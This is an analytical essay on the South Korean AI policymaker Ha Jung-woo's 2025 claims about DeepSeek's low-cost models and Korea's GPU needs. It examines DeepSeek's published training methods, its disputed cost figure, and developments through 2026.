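# Ha Jung-woo on DeepSeek and low-cost AI development

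## Who Ha Jung-woo is and what DeepSeek released

Ha Jung-woo is a South Korean computer scientist who ran AI research at Naver, the country's dominant internet company, and has since become one of South Korea's main AI policymakers. In January and February 2025, while still at Naver, he commented publicly on DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up whose new models seemed to rival the best American ones at a small fraction of the cost. He argued that countries and companies with existing AI expertise could now compete without spending on the American scale. He also argued that DeepSeek's published cost was far below the real one, and that the Korean government should therefore buy many more AI chips. It is important to establish whether these claims are consistent, since the first suggests that AI development is cheap and the second that it is expensive.

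Naver and DeepSeek both make foundation models, which are large AI models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many uses. In *초거대AI가 불러온 대변화와 우리의 대응전략*, a set of slides on the changes that very large models bring and how Korea should respond, Ha (2024) compared making such a model to cooking. In the first stage, making the broth, the model learns from hundreds of billions to trillions of words. In the second, the cooking itself, developers train it further on a far smaller set of good examples, usually thousands or tens of thousands, from a field such as finance. Once a service is running, developers use people's reactions to it for another round of training. The first stage takes most of the computation, which developers do on GPUs (graphics processing units), the type of chip used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 was the usual reference GPU in early 2025.

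### Ha's career

Ha was born in Busan in 1977 and studied computer science at Seoul National University through his doctorate. He joined Naver Labs in 2015, led the Clova AI Research group for three years from 2017, and became head of Naver AI Lab in October 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver's Ha Jungwoo Appointed as Chief of AI for Lee Administration*. He also led development of HyperCLOVA X, Naver's main language model. By the time of DeepSeek's releases, he headed both AI innovation at Naver Cloud and the Future AI Center, a long-term research unit. SEMICON Korea's *Jung-Woo Ha*, a speaker's biography, credits him with more than 40 papers at leading AI conferences in five years.

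By then he also sat on several government advisory bodies and sometimes spoke at more than 40 events in a month. The Asia Business Daily described him as the industry's representative voice. He had built a large model himself when he commented on DeepSeek, and his employer had a stake in what the government did next.

On 15 June 2025 President Lee Jae-myung appointed Ha the first senior presidential secretary for AI, a post that covered the country's investment in AI infrastructure (The Korea Times, 2025). Ha had asked the state for chips on the industry's behalf less than five months earlier, and he was now helping to decide how the state would spend its money on them. He left the post to run for the ruling Democratic Party in a parliamentary by-election in Busan on 3 June 2026. He lost to Han Dong-hoon by 1,382 votes, with 41.26 percent to Han's 42.96 percent (Jane Han, 2026, *Han stages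 comeback with Busan parliamentary by-election victory*).

Ha returned in less than three months, becoming standing vice chair of the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy on 30 August 2026 (Jie, 2026, *Korea's AI chief puts execution at heart of national AI push*). The president heads the council, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, and Ha's job carries ministerial rank (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He still held the job on 25 November 2026, when *AMCHAM, AI policy chief discuss ways to deepen US-Korea cooperation* (Lee, 2026) covered his meeting with the American Chamber of Commerce in Korea.

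### Sovereign AI before DeepSeek

Koreans associate Ha most with the idea of sovereign AI, a country's ability to build and run AI with its own models, data, computing and staff, without depending on foreign firms. Some accounts of his view, such as Bizhankook's *Naver Cloud Center Head Ha Jung-woo Appointed as Senior Presidential Secretary*, add that the AI must understand and reflect the nation's language, culture, institutions and values.

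Ha usually argues for knowledge of Korean culture and independence from foreign developers together, but a model can have the first without the second. Anyone can download and use the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers it has learned (Korean press reports usually call such models "open source"). A Korean company could take one from abroad, train it further on Korean material and produce a model that handles Korean culture quite well. That would meet much of the requirement about content, but the company would still rely on a foreign developer for the underlying model. The cultural argument alone cannot settle how much that reliance matters.

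In his April 2024 slides, Ha described cultural bias in AI as a loop. A model trained mostly on English-language data keeps showing its users content with the biases of that data, people who have absorbed those biases produce new data, and the next model learns from it. As an example of bias, he cited a model that used the name Sea of Japan for the sea Koreans call the East Sea. On the same slide, he presented sovereign AI as a way to prevent cultural, technical and economic dependence and to keep the world's AI diverse. The naming error is a real grievance in Korea, but one such error doesn't establish that the whole loop occurs.

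Another slide listed the dangers of generative AI: false output, disinformation, help with weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control. Beside the list, Ha concluded that the biggest threat was not being competitive in AI.

By August 2024, Ha thought Korea was on the verge of losing the race to develop sovereign AI, despite having started earlier than most countries. He told Yoo (2024), in *South Korea fears losing race for AI leadership, Naver's AI expert says*, that neither the state nor private investors were putting in enough money. He said France, Germany, Japan and Canada had support packages worth billions of dollars, while Korea was hesitant or unable to invest directly. He also complained that Korea had begun training AI specialists across many subjects as early as 2019, but they were leaving. He wanted the government and parliament to pass narrower laws that promoted the industry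 first, rather than copy the European Union's AI Act.

Ha wanted large public investment in AI at least five months before DeepSeek released R1. When he asked for GPUs in February 2025, he was giving a new reason for an old request. His comments on DeepSeek should be read with that in mind, since he would probably have asked for the money anyway. His confidence in Korean skill also predated DeepSeek. The April slides presented Naver as one of the first three in the world to build a model of this size, with its 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA of May 2021.

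Another caveat is that Naver sold sovereign AI. Yoo said the company was offering its models and cloud infrastructure to countries worried about depending on the United States or China, and had already won contracts in Saudi Arabia. In one of his slides, Ha openly combined the defence of Korea's AI sovereignty with Naver's expansion abroad, under the heading of going global with sovereign AI.

According to The Diplomat's *South Korea's Sovereign AI Gambit*, critics in Korea dismissed sovereign AI as "marketing jargon" that suited Naver's commercial interests. Support from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, deepened the skepticism, since a chipmaker gains when every country decides that it needs its own AI. The article says the idea also met a cool reception because governments at the time were discussing AI mainly in terms of international cooperation, at the safety summits in Britain in 2023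 and Seoul in 2024, and because many Koreans heard the talk of sovereignty as *guk-ppong*, slang for chauvinist enthusiasm.

The suspicion was fair, but Ha's interest as a seller was a reason to check his claims, not to reject them. His central claim, that Korea could build competitive models of its own if it had the means, was testable. In 2024 it still lacked an example of someone outside the richest American companies building such a model.

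### What DeepSeek released

DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose language model, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that works through a problem in steps before it answers. The Korea Times' *Is China's DeepSeek blessing or curse for Korean chipmakers?* reported that R1's performance was comparable to that of o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. Both DeepSeek models were open-weight.

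DeepSeek's low stated cost, which Deloitte (2025) reports as $5.57 million, and the chips it used alarmed investors. American export controls kept Nvidia's best GPUs out of China. DeepSeek said it had used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with those controls, with reduced computing performance and slower data transfer. More efficient algorithms had apparently compensated for the weaker chips.

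Nvidia's share price depended on investors expecting better AI to need ever more of its best chips. That expectation looked doubtful if a little-known Chinese company could match OpenAI with fewer and weaker chips, and Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value on 27 January. The Korean stock exchange was closed for Lunar New Year. When it reopened on Friday 31 January, shares in SK hynix, almost the only supplier of the most advanced memory in Nvidia's GPUs, fell 9.8 percent. Shares in Samsung Electronics, which hoped to become another supplier, fell 2.4 percent.

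Song Myung-sup, an analyst at iM Securities, told The Korea Times that the old belief that AI growth requires large-scale investment no longer held. But Lee Jong-hwan, a professor of semiconductor engineering at Sangmyung University, said the same algorithm could do even better on Nvidia's high-performance chips, and that Korean memory makers might see more demand as the market grew. They disagreed about whether efficiency reduces the need for chips or makes each chip more valuable. Requesting more GPUs in response to DeepSeek makes sense only if something like Lee's view is right.

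DeepSeek's release threatened to hurt Korea, which makes memory for AI chips, if it weakened demand. But it also encouraged Korea's hopes of building its own foundation models by showing that a company under American export controls could come close to the leading developers. The Diplomat credits this encouragement with ending the stalemate over sovereign AI, because Korean decision-makers no longer thought that only the United States could compete.

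### Korea's chips at the start of 2025

Korea had few GPUs for its ambitions. The whole country had 1,961 H100s in 2023, according to the National AI Committee (국가인공지능위원회) in *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), a government paper of 20 February 2025 on expanding AI computing. The figure came from a state-backed software institute's survey of the AI industry. Lim (2025), in *South Korea wants to stockpile 10,000 GPUs*, repeated a figure of about 2,000 from the news agency Yonhap, very likely the same count. An H100 cost around 50 million won, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Up to 5 Trillion Won Sought... "GPU Supplementary Budget Gains Momentum"*, so Korea's entire stock would have cost some 98 billion won, or about $67 million.

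The committee compared this number with DeepSeek's. The Chinese company said it had used only 2,000 H800s, which surprised people around the world, yet all of Korea had owned only about that many high-end GPUs in 2023. The committee took this as a sign of how serious the Korean shortage was. The comparison slightly overstates the shortage in one way, because the count was more than a year old and Korean companies had presumably bought more GPUs since then. It also understates the shortage, because DeepSeek could use its chips on one model, while the Korean total covered every company, university and laboratory in the country.

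The same paper shows how the shortage affected a Korean developer. A company identified only as "L", evidently LG, trained a model of 32 billion parameters on 512 H100s in 120 days. A foreign company, "M", evidently Meta, trained one of 405 billion parameters on about 16,000 H100s in 54 days. Meta's model was nearly thirteen times as large but took less than half as long to train. Slow training delays a product and also limits how much a team can experiment, because a team that waits four months for a result can try very few ideas in a year.

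Universities were worse off. KAIST, the country's leading science and engineering university, had about 40 GPU servers for national projects, but only two had H100s, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST Has Only Two H100 Servers for National Projects*. A KAIST official said a server recently donated to the university was second-hand. Researchers at Korea University joined a waiting list for GPUs. The head of one small company, Maum AI, said it had spent a year's revenue on 100 H100s and that good researchers then joined to build their careers there. This suggests that the shortage of chips Ha complained of contributed to the loss of talent he also complained of.

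Before DeepSeek's releases, the science ministry already planned to secure 30,000 GPUs by 2030. On 22 January 2025 the government began work on a National AI Computing Center, a joint venture with private companies that was to hold the equivalent of at least 15,000 H100s. The centre is unlikely to have been a response to the shock from DeepSeek, although The Diplomat presents the January announcements that way. Work began two days after R1 appeared and five days before Nvidia's shares collapsed, and officials had discussed AI computing with outside experts on 3 January.

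The figure of 30,000 GPUs had little basis. On 4 February, a reporter asked the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, whether there was scientific evidence for it. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Sang-im "Must Secure 15,000 GPUs Within the Year"*, he replied that ChatGPT was said to have needed 15,000 GPUs for training, and that Korea would surely need about twice as many. Even if the ministry had met its target on time, Korea would have had a fifth as many GPUs in 2030 as the 150,000 H100s that the research firm Omdia attributed to Meta in 2023.

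## The claim that skilled latecomers can compete without American-scale spending

On 28 January 2025, a day after Nvidia's shares fell, Ha introduced a paper on DeepSeek's architecture in a Facebook post. He wrote that countries or companies that had "accumulated a certain level of AI capability" could create AI competitive with that of the big American technology companies without astronomical, American-style investment. He thought this could bring AI to many more people. The Asia Business Daily's *Korean AI Expert Warns "DeepSeek Collects Even Keyboard Input Rhythms"* quoted the post.

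Ha claimed only that mid-sized countries with "a certain level" of existing capability could now build a competitive model, not that any mid-sized country could. He did not define that level, which makes the claim hard to refute, because one can always say that a country that failed wasn't skilled enough.

At a National Assembly Library discussion of AI policy under the second Trump administration on 18 February, he said DeepSeek had disclosed a lot of information about generative AI, making it possible to enter the market without astronomical investment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Emergence Sparks US-China Open Source Hegemony Competition*. This claim is weaker than January's, because a company can enter a market with a product that is cheap or good at Korean and still be far behind the American leaders.

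Together, the two statements suggest the following argument. Efficient methods lower the cost of building a strong model, and DeepSeek published its methods, so others can use them. People who can apply those methods therefore matter more than large amounts of capital, and Korea has such people.

Naver, Ha's employer, saw DeepSeek the same way. The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Choi Suyeon "DeepSeek's Appearance is Innovative"* reported that its chief executive, Choi Soo-yeon, said on 7 February that DeepSeek had shown how a latecomer could catch up with relatively small investments. But on the same call she also spoke of keeping the gap with the leaders from widening, and said Naver was open to using other companies' models. Three days earlier, Kakao, another large Korean internet company, had announced a partnership with OpenAI and planned to use OpenAI's models in its services.

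In the paper it considered two days after Ha's talk, the National AI Committee (국가인공지능위원회) said that Korean models were more than a year behind American ones and that the country was short of top AI researchers. This suggests that Korea was short of skill as well as chips, but it doesn't contradict Ha, because a country can be a year behind and still have "a certain level" of capability.

### Dependence and privacy

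In the February talk, Ha predicted a contest between American and Chinese open-source AI. He expected open models to end up in robots, devices, cloud services and data centres, so that whoever dominated this ecosystem would largely control the whole supply chain. He said Korea should strengthen its own open-source ecosystem rather than become completely dependent on those of the United States and China. This position allows for using foreign models, as long as Korea has an alternative.

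He then listed what Korea would still need, even without "astronomical" investment: spending on GPUs, data centres and data; wider use of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user); and more trained people. He also suggested helping Southeast Asian, Arab and Latin American countries to digitise their data, which could then be used to train AI.

Ha had already warned people about DeepSeek's own service. On 27 January he wrote that its privacy policy let it collect keyboard input patterns and rhythms, IP addresses, device IDs and cookies, and store the information on servers in China. When someone asked whether the very low price for developers might be a way of collecting personal information, he replied, "The likelihood is quite high." South Korea's intelligence service announced similar findings on 9 February. *딥시크(DeepSeek)의 등장과 영향* (이 and 유, 2025), a brief from a state-backed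 software policy institute, reports that the agency found excessive data collection, unlimited sharing with advertisers and storage abroad.

The findings support Ha's warning, but not his guess about the motive for the price. A more ordinary explanation is that DeepSeek's engineering makes the models cheap to run. The warning applies only to DeepSeek's app and online service. A Korean company that downloads the open-weight model and runs it on its own machines does not have to send its users' data to China, so Ha could distrust the service and recommend learning from the model without contradicting himself.

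### How DeepSeek saved computation

V3 is a mixture of experts, a design in which much of the network is split into many small sub-networks, called experts, and only a few of them work on each piece of text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the model scores the experts and sends the token to the eight with the highest scores, as well as to shared experts that process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them, or 5.5 percent, on any one token, according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Training it therefore takes roughly as much computation per token as training an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters, though V3 can store far more information.

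If a model with this design sends too many tokens to a few experts, the GPUs holding those experts fall behind while others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable number to each expert's routing score. After every training step, the software slightly lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. The number affects only which experts receive a token, not how much weight their outputs carry. DeepSeek also kept a very small conventional penalty.

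Another saving comes from the attention mechanism, which lets the model refer back to earlier text. A standard model stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every token it has processed, and with long texts these fill the GPU's memory. V3 stores one much shorter list of numbers per token and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. DeepSeek adopted this mainly to make the finished model cheaper to run, so it affects the price of the service more than the cost of training.

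DeepSeek also did most of V3's heavy arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. These cover a narrow range, and one extreme value can make every value scaled with it inaccurate. DeepSeek's engineers scaled the numbers in small groups, such as 128 values at a time, so that an extreme value would affect only its own group. They also found that the H800 added up 8-bit products too imprecisely, with errors of nearly 2 percent in one test, so they moved the partial sums to a more precise part of the chip at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the 16-bit result.

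DeepSeek dealt with the H800's slow data transfer differently. V3's experts are spread across many machines, so tokens must constantly move between machines, and the GPUs would otherwise have spent about as long communicating as computing. DeepSeek wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that moves data for one batch while the chips compute on another. It also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, because links between machines had less than a third of the bandwidth of links inside them.

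The full training of V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours. Meta reported 30.84 million for its 405-billion-parameter model, about eleven times as many, and on better chips. The National AI Committee's figure of 54 days for Meta's model covered only part of its training. DeepSeek reported that V3 outperformed every other open model. Even if DeepSeek's tests somewhat overstated V3's performance, V3 took far less computation to train than Meta's model.

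R1 added reinforcement learning, in which a model tries to solve problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company describes starting from V3 and using problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and fixed rules scored them for correctness and format. The training method then compared each score with the rest of its group:

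$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of one answer and $A_i$ is its advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose four of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The older standard method usually trains a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how good an answer is. DeepSeek's method needs neither a second model of this kind nor worked solutions written by people.

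On AIME, an American mathematics competition, the accuracy of the first version, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during this training. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added several thousand readable examples and further rounds of training to make R1. Training R1-Zero still took a lot of computing, since it ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long.

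### What an outsider could copy

The Asia Business Daily wrote that DeepSeek had disclosed its design methods and algorithms "entirely". Ha's phrase, "a lot", is more accurate. The papers set out the expert routing, compressed attention memory and reinforcement learning in equations and give many of the settings, and anyone can download the finished models. A competent team could reproduce these methods but would still have to find its own training text, because DeepSeek did not release the 14.8 trillion tokens it reported using.

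Low-precision training is harder to copy. The method is public, but part of it works around a defect in one generation of Nvidia chips, so a team with other hardware would have to adapt it.

The software that kept DeepSeek's 2,048 GPUs busy is the hardest part to reproduce. DeepSeek's engineers built their training framework from scratch, designed the communication code around their own cluster's network, and wrote parts of it in PTX, a low-level Nvidia language. The paper shows other teams that this can work and roughly how, but they would have to redo most of the engineering. This supports Ha's view that skill is what counts. But engineers acquire this skill by working on large clusters, and Korea was short of the GPUs to build them, so skill and capital are harder to separate than his argument suggests.

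DeepSeek also used a much cheaper method called distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It trained smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on 800,000 samples prepared for R1's training. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6 percent on AIME, against 63.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini. DeepSeek found that distillation worked better than applying reinforcement learning to the small model directly. A Korean company could do the same at little cost, but it would then depend on whoever built the stronger model, which Ha wanted to avoid.

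### The objection to a "Korean DeepSeek"

Seo Yong-seok, a professor of future strategy at KAIST, rejected the idea of a "Korean-style DeepSeek" in *The Wave of AI Innovation*, a February 2025 column in The Asia Business Daily. He argued that the United States and China led in AI because they had huge populations, data and capital as well as good technology. Korea had none of these on the same scale, so spending heavily to catch up could be inefficient. He wanted Korea to put AI into industries where it was already strong, such as semiconductors, cars, displays and shipbuilding. For security, it could rely on an American "AI umbrella", much as it does on the nuclear one.

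The point about population and data is the weakest. V3 was trained mainly on English and Chinese text, much of which developers in any country can gather, and R1's reinforcement learning needed problems with checkable answers rather than millions of users. A small population limits the supply of Korean text and usage records, but these matter more for making a good Korean product than for a model's general ability.

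The objection about capital is stronger, and DeepSeek's success weakened it less than it seemed to. A hedge fund owned DeepSeek, which is from China, one of the two countries that Seo treated as exceptions. Its success showed that a company could approach the American leaders with far less computation than people had assumed, but not that a company outside those two countries could do so.

Seo's question about priorities would remain even if Ha were right about costs. When strong open models are free to download, a shipbuilder can use one that no Korean company trained, so DeepSeek's release also strengthened the case for concentrating on applications. To answer this, Ha has to argue that relying on foreign models is dangerous in itself, which doesn't depend on how efficiently DeepSeek trained V3.

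### DeepSeek turns to outside capital

DeepSeek raised outside money for the first time in 2026, taking in more than $7.4 billion (about 11.1 trillion won) at a valuation above $50 billion, according to *딥시크, 첫 외부 투자로 11조원 확보…中 AI 대표주자 부상* (한, 17 June 2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in about $3 billion, and the other investors included the internet company Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a Chinese state fund. Industry analysts said DeepSeek turned to outside investors because models were becoming more expensive to develop and competition for staff was growing. DeepSeek, which reportedly had fewer than 200 employees in 2025, also announced plans to at least double the size of every department, according to *11조 실탄 쥔 中 딥시크, 조직 2배로 키운다* (장, 2026).

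DeepSeek's $7.4 billion fundraising counts against the idea that skill can replace capital over the long run. DeepSeek had more relevant skill than almost any other latecomer, and it still wanted billions of dollars to keep competing. Even with that money, it remained far behind OpenAI and Anthropic in funding. The fundraising does not refute the narrower claim that a skilled team can reach a strong position cheaply, since DeepSeek did so before it raised the money.

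In July DeepSeek paused its second funding round after remarks attributed to Liang spread online. Chinese media reported that he had told investors that China had not closed the gap with the United States and that DeepSeek depended on Nvidia chips to develop its AI. 송 (2026) noted in *딥시크, 2차 투자유치 잠정 중단…엔비디아 의존 발언이 불씨* that Bloomberg could not verify the transcript, so the remarks are weak evidence. If genuine, they count against Ha's January claim, because the company that inspired it would be admitting that efficient methods had not been enough to catch up.

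DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals have nevertheless taken business from the leaders. According to 장, the share of tokens going to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models fell from 72 percent to 33 percent in the year to June 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care about price more than most, so the figure overstates the change in the whole market. It still supports Ha's February claim about entering the market, at least for Chinese companies.

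Ha now stresses how much help companies need. On 8 September 2026 he said that no country apart from the United States and China could compete in AI by leaving it to the private sector alone, according to Financial News' *Government and Companies Must Become One Team* (2026). His January 2025 post had referred to "countries or companies" without including this condition. He had wanted public investment even before that post, so his 2026 remarks add the missing condition more than they reverse his view.

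### The distillation dispute

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Stan's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) lists the other five as Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities, and had used the results to train both V3 and R1. They described distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and said it made their development much faster and cheaper.

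If DeepSeek trained its models on the outputs of American ones, it owed part of its low cost to American companies' spending. Another latecomer could not get the same result from the published methods alone, because it would also need a stronger model to learn from. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competitors, and a Korean company that hoped to work with American companies would have much to lose by breaking those terms.

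The alleged distillation was too small to account for the efficiency of V3's main training, which came from the design and engineering. The agencies described billions of tokens extracted by all six companies, whereas V3 alone was trained on 14.8 trillion. Distillation could account for much more of the later training, where a few hundred thousand good examples make a large difference. R1-Zero's improvement through reinforcement learning is some evidence that DeepSeek could also produce reasoning ability itself, though R1-Zero started from V3, which the agencies say had already benefited from distillation.

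Distillation was at most one of several reasons for V3's low cost, but its role in R1's low cost is less clear. The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but object to the scale of the copying and to how the companies got around access limits. The accusations weaken Ha's argument because DeepSeek probably had more than published methods and skilled staff.

### Algorithms and compute

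Broader evidence supports Ha on how quickly costs fall. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that the training computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year, according to a summary by Epoch AI, an AI research group. At that rate, a developer two years behind the leader needs about one thirty-sixth of the computation the leader used to reach the same level. The researchers put many tests on a single scale, then estimated how much of the improvement in models came from more computation and how much from better software.

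The saving for followers may be larger still. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked only at models that reached a given level of capability with less computation than any before them. It estimated that the computation needed fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year between 2023 and 2025. This method would count savings from distillation as algorithmic progress, so some of the gain may depend on having a leader to copy.

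Both estimates concern the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability. Ha's January post was about being competitive with the American companies, which keep improving their models. Those companies can also read DeepSeek's papers and apply the same methods with many more chips. Latecomers could therefore reach a given level cheaply and still never catch up with them.

The most recent evidence is from December 2026, when Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the American developer Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026) that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in models' abilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the most capable in existence, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24, by the usual rule of thumb of six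 operations per active parameter per token. Some of the best models of 2026 therefore needed at most about thirty times as much computation as V3, an amount within reach of a large company or a government outside the United States.

That is good evidence for Ha's view that knowing how to train a model matters more than spending on the training run. But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test the ideas that become better algorithms. Skilled latecomers can use DeepSeek's methods because DeepSeek published them. To match methods that Anthropic has kept private, they would have to repeat many of the experiments, which would take far more GPUs than a single training run.

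## The disputed cost figure and the request for GPUs

Ha had already made a similar point about experiments on 4 February 2025, at an emergency meeting on the "DeepSeek shock" held by the Democratic Party, then in opposition. Korean reports had put the cost of V3 at 8 billion won. Ha said this figure left out the trial and error of development, according to The Asia Business Daily. He argued that the cheap Chinese model was a reason to buy more chips, because Korea's researchers and start-ups needed much more computing to experiment.

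The next day he spoke at a meeting of the Ministry of SMEs and Startups. The Asia Business Daily's *Possible Korean DeepSeek with GPU Secured through Public-Private Investment* quotes him as saying that the 8 billion won covered only one training run, not earlier failures or researchers' pay. At the meeting, Ha also repeated his view that strong AI did not require American-style spending.

He evidently saw no contradiction between the two claims, and the sums support him. The most he suggested spending that week was 2 trillion won. That is far more than 8 billion won, but a tiny fraction of the roughly 730 trillion won planned for Stargate, the American data-centre project announced in January.

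### What DeepSeek's figure covered

The 8 billion won comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, in which DeepSeek multiplied the GPU time it had used by an assumed rental price:

$$2{,}788{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours} \times \$2 = \$5{,}576{,}000$$

The main training on text took 2.664 million of those GPU hours. Another 119,000 went into extending the length of text the model could handle, and 5,000 into post-training, which makes the model a usable assistant. DeepSeek described the cluster as its own, so the $5.576 million is an estimate of what the time would have cost to rent rather than what DeepSeek paid.

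DeepSeek added that the total covered only V3's "official training" and excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. Ha was right, but his correction applied more to press coverage than to DeepSeek's own statement. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Why DeepSeek AI is a breakthrough for some, a threat for others* (2025) had quoted this exclusion on 31 January, four days before he spoke.

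The Asia Business Daily's English report of the 4 February meeting misstates his explanation. It reports him as saying that the money covered only costs incurred "after the model was completed and operational", but the hours DeepSeek counted ended when the model was finished. The Korea Times' *Calls grow for stronger AI infrastructure in Korea amid rise of DeepSeek* reports him as saying that the figure represented only the successful model. That account fits both the technical report and what he said the next day.

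DeepSeek reported that V3's training had no irrecoverable jumps in error and that it never had to return to an earlier saved version, so any "failures" came before the final run. DeepSeek did not say how many there were or what they cost, and they could have been small tests instead of abandoned full-size runs.

Ha is right about pay, because a calculation of GPU rent leaves out salaries. The amount he reportedly gave, 2 billion won per researcher, is doubtful, because two weeks later he put annual pay at the world's ten leading companies at about 700 million won. But his argument holds with lower salaries too. The National AI Committee reported that one Korean company's starting pay for an AI researcher with a doctorate was 414 million won. At that rate, a hundred researchers would cost 41 billion won a year, five times the cost of V3's run.

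The figure also excludes the cost of training R1, although many reports gave it as R1's cost. V3 learned some of its reasoning from an R1-series model during post-training, and the 5,000 hours do not include training that model.

*Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, criticises the practice of reporting a single dollar figure, with V3 as the example. Such totals can miss a lot of computing. To choose one setting, the learning rate, for one stage of post-training, the Olmo team ran four versions on 256 GPUs each for 36 hours. That comes to almost 37,000 GPU-hours, more than seven times what DeepSeek counted for all of V3's post-training.

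### Why a cheap run can need expensive chips

At 50 million won each, 20,000 H100s would cost 1 trillion won. Ha told the lawmakers that high-performance networking could bring this to 2 trillion. At the same price per chip, a cluster the size of the one used to train V3, with 2,048 chips, would cost about 102 billion won, or roughly twice that with networking. Renting that cluster for the roughly 57 days of computing that V3's training took would cost 8 billion won.

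Most of the gap comes from how long the buyer keeps the chips. At $2 an hour, renting a GPU continuously for about two years costs as much as buying an H100. This comparison is rough because the rent is for the weaker H800 and the purchase price excludes electricity. Renting therefore makes sense for a developer that needs one successful run, while buying makes sense for a developer or country that will keep the chips busy for years with experiments, failed attempts and later models.

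Ha's best argument was that a single failure could cost several billion won, so with Korea's existing computing it was hard to attempt anything that hadn't been thoroughly validated. Slow training makes this worse. The training DeepSeek counted for V3 would take about 227 days on 512 GPUs, the number LG had used, but less than 12 days on 10,000 if the software scaled perfectly. A team with 512 GPUs will sensibly stick to methods that others have shown to work, which makes it unlikely to find a better one.

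This explains how a final run can be cheap when the research capacity behind it is expensive, but it doesn't show that Korea needed 20,000 GPUs. DeepSeek had already paid for the experiments missing from its cost figure, and a Korean team that adopts its published methods doesn't have to repeat them all. Ha's case for latecomers relied on this kind of copying, which weakens his argument from the missing costs, because those costs matter less to a latecomer the more it can copy. To justify the GPUs, he had to assume that Korean teams would do original research or that copying would itself take many attempts. Both are plausible, but he didn't argue for either in any detail.

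He also never estimated the full cost. When Hwang Jeonga, the Democratic Party committee's chair, asked how much computing the state should support, he answered, "The more, the better." By 18 February he wanted about 50,000 chips by the following year and about 500,000 by 2030, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Democrats Focus Intensely on 'AI Support Measures' at Supplementary Budget Meeting*. At 50 million won each, 500,000 chips would cost 25 trillion won. Nothing learned about DeepSeek's costs in those two weeks could explain the increase.

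The larger numbers included NPUs, chips designed specifically for AI calculations, which several Korean companies make. Ha said the best GPUs might become hard to import if governments treated them as strategic assets. This was a reason to develop Korean chips in the long run, but the danger was not immediate. Lim reported that the export rules Washington had proposed in January would essentially exempt some allies, including Korea.

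### The estimates from LG and Upstage

Other Korean developers gave their own figures that week. Bae Kyung-hoon, then head of LG AI Research, told a science ministry meeting on 6 February that Exaone 3.5 32B had cost 7 billion won, less than V3. But V3 has 21 times as many parameters, so the figure doesn't show that LG could have built V3 for the same money. The 7 billion won also seems to cover only a single training run. The National AI Committee described training on 512 H100s for 120 days, which is 1.47 million GPU-hours at about $3.30 each.

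In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Experts call on Korea to form 'DeepSeek-pursuing' task force* (2025), Bae said the entire development of one language model cost less than 40 billion won. That is up to about six times the cost of the run, which supports Ha's point about hidden costs. But if the same ratio held for V3, its full cost would be about 46 billion won, the price of about 900 H100s. The ratio could be too low, because LG had so few chips that it may have experimented less than DeepSeek. Even so, it suggests that one good model costs far less than 1 trillion won to develop.

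Bae thought matching o3, OpenAI's newest reasoning model, would take about 2,000 H200s (a later version of the H100) and 100 billion won. He wanted the government to give at least that much to each company that could make progress immediately.

Upstage, a Korean AI start-up, gave two very different estimates of what Korean companies would need to match DeepSeek. Its chief technology officer, Lee Hwal-seok, said on 5 February that they could develop similar models if they had 15,000 GPUs and concentrated on the work for two years. The National AI Committee's paper quotes the head of company "U", evidently Upstage, as expecting ten companies like DeepSeek by the end of 2025 if the government shared 10,000 GPUs among ten firms.

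The committee assumed in its calculation that a company needs 2,000 H100s to develop a model. Lending that many to ten companies, for half a year each, would take 10,000 H100s. The table converts these estimates into GPU-hours, ignoring differences between chips.

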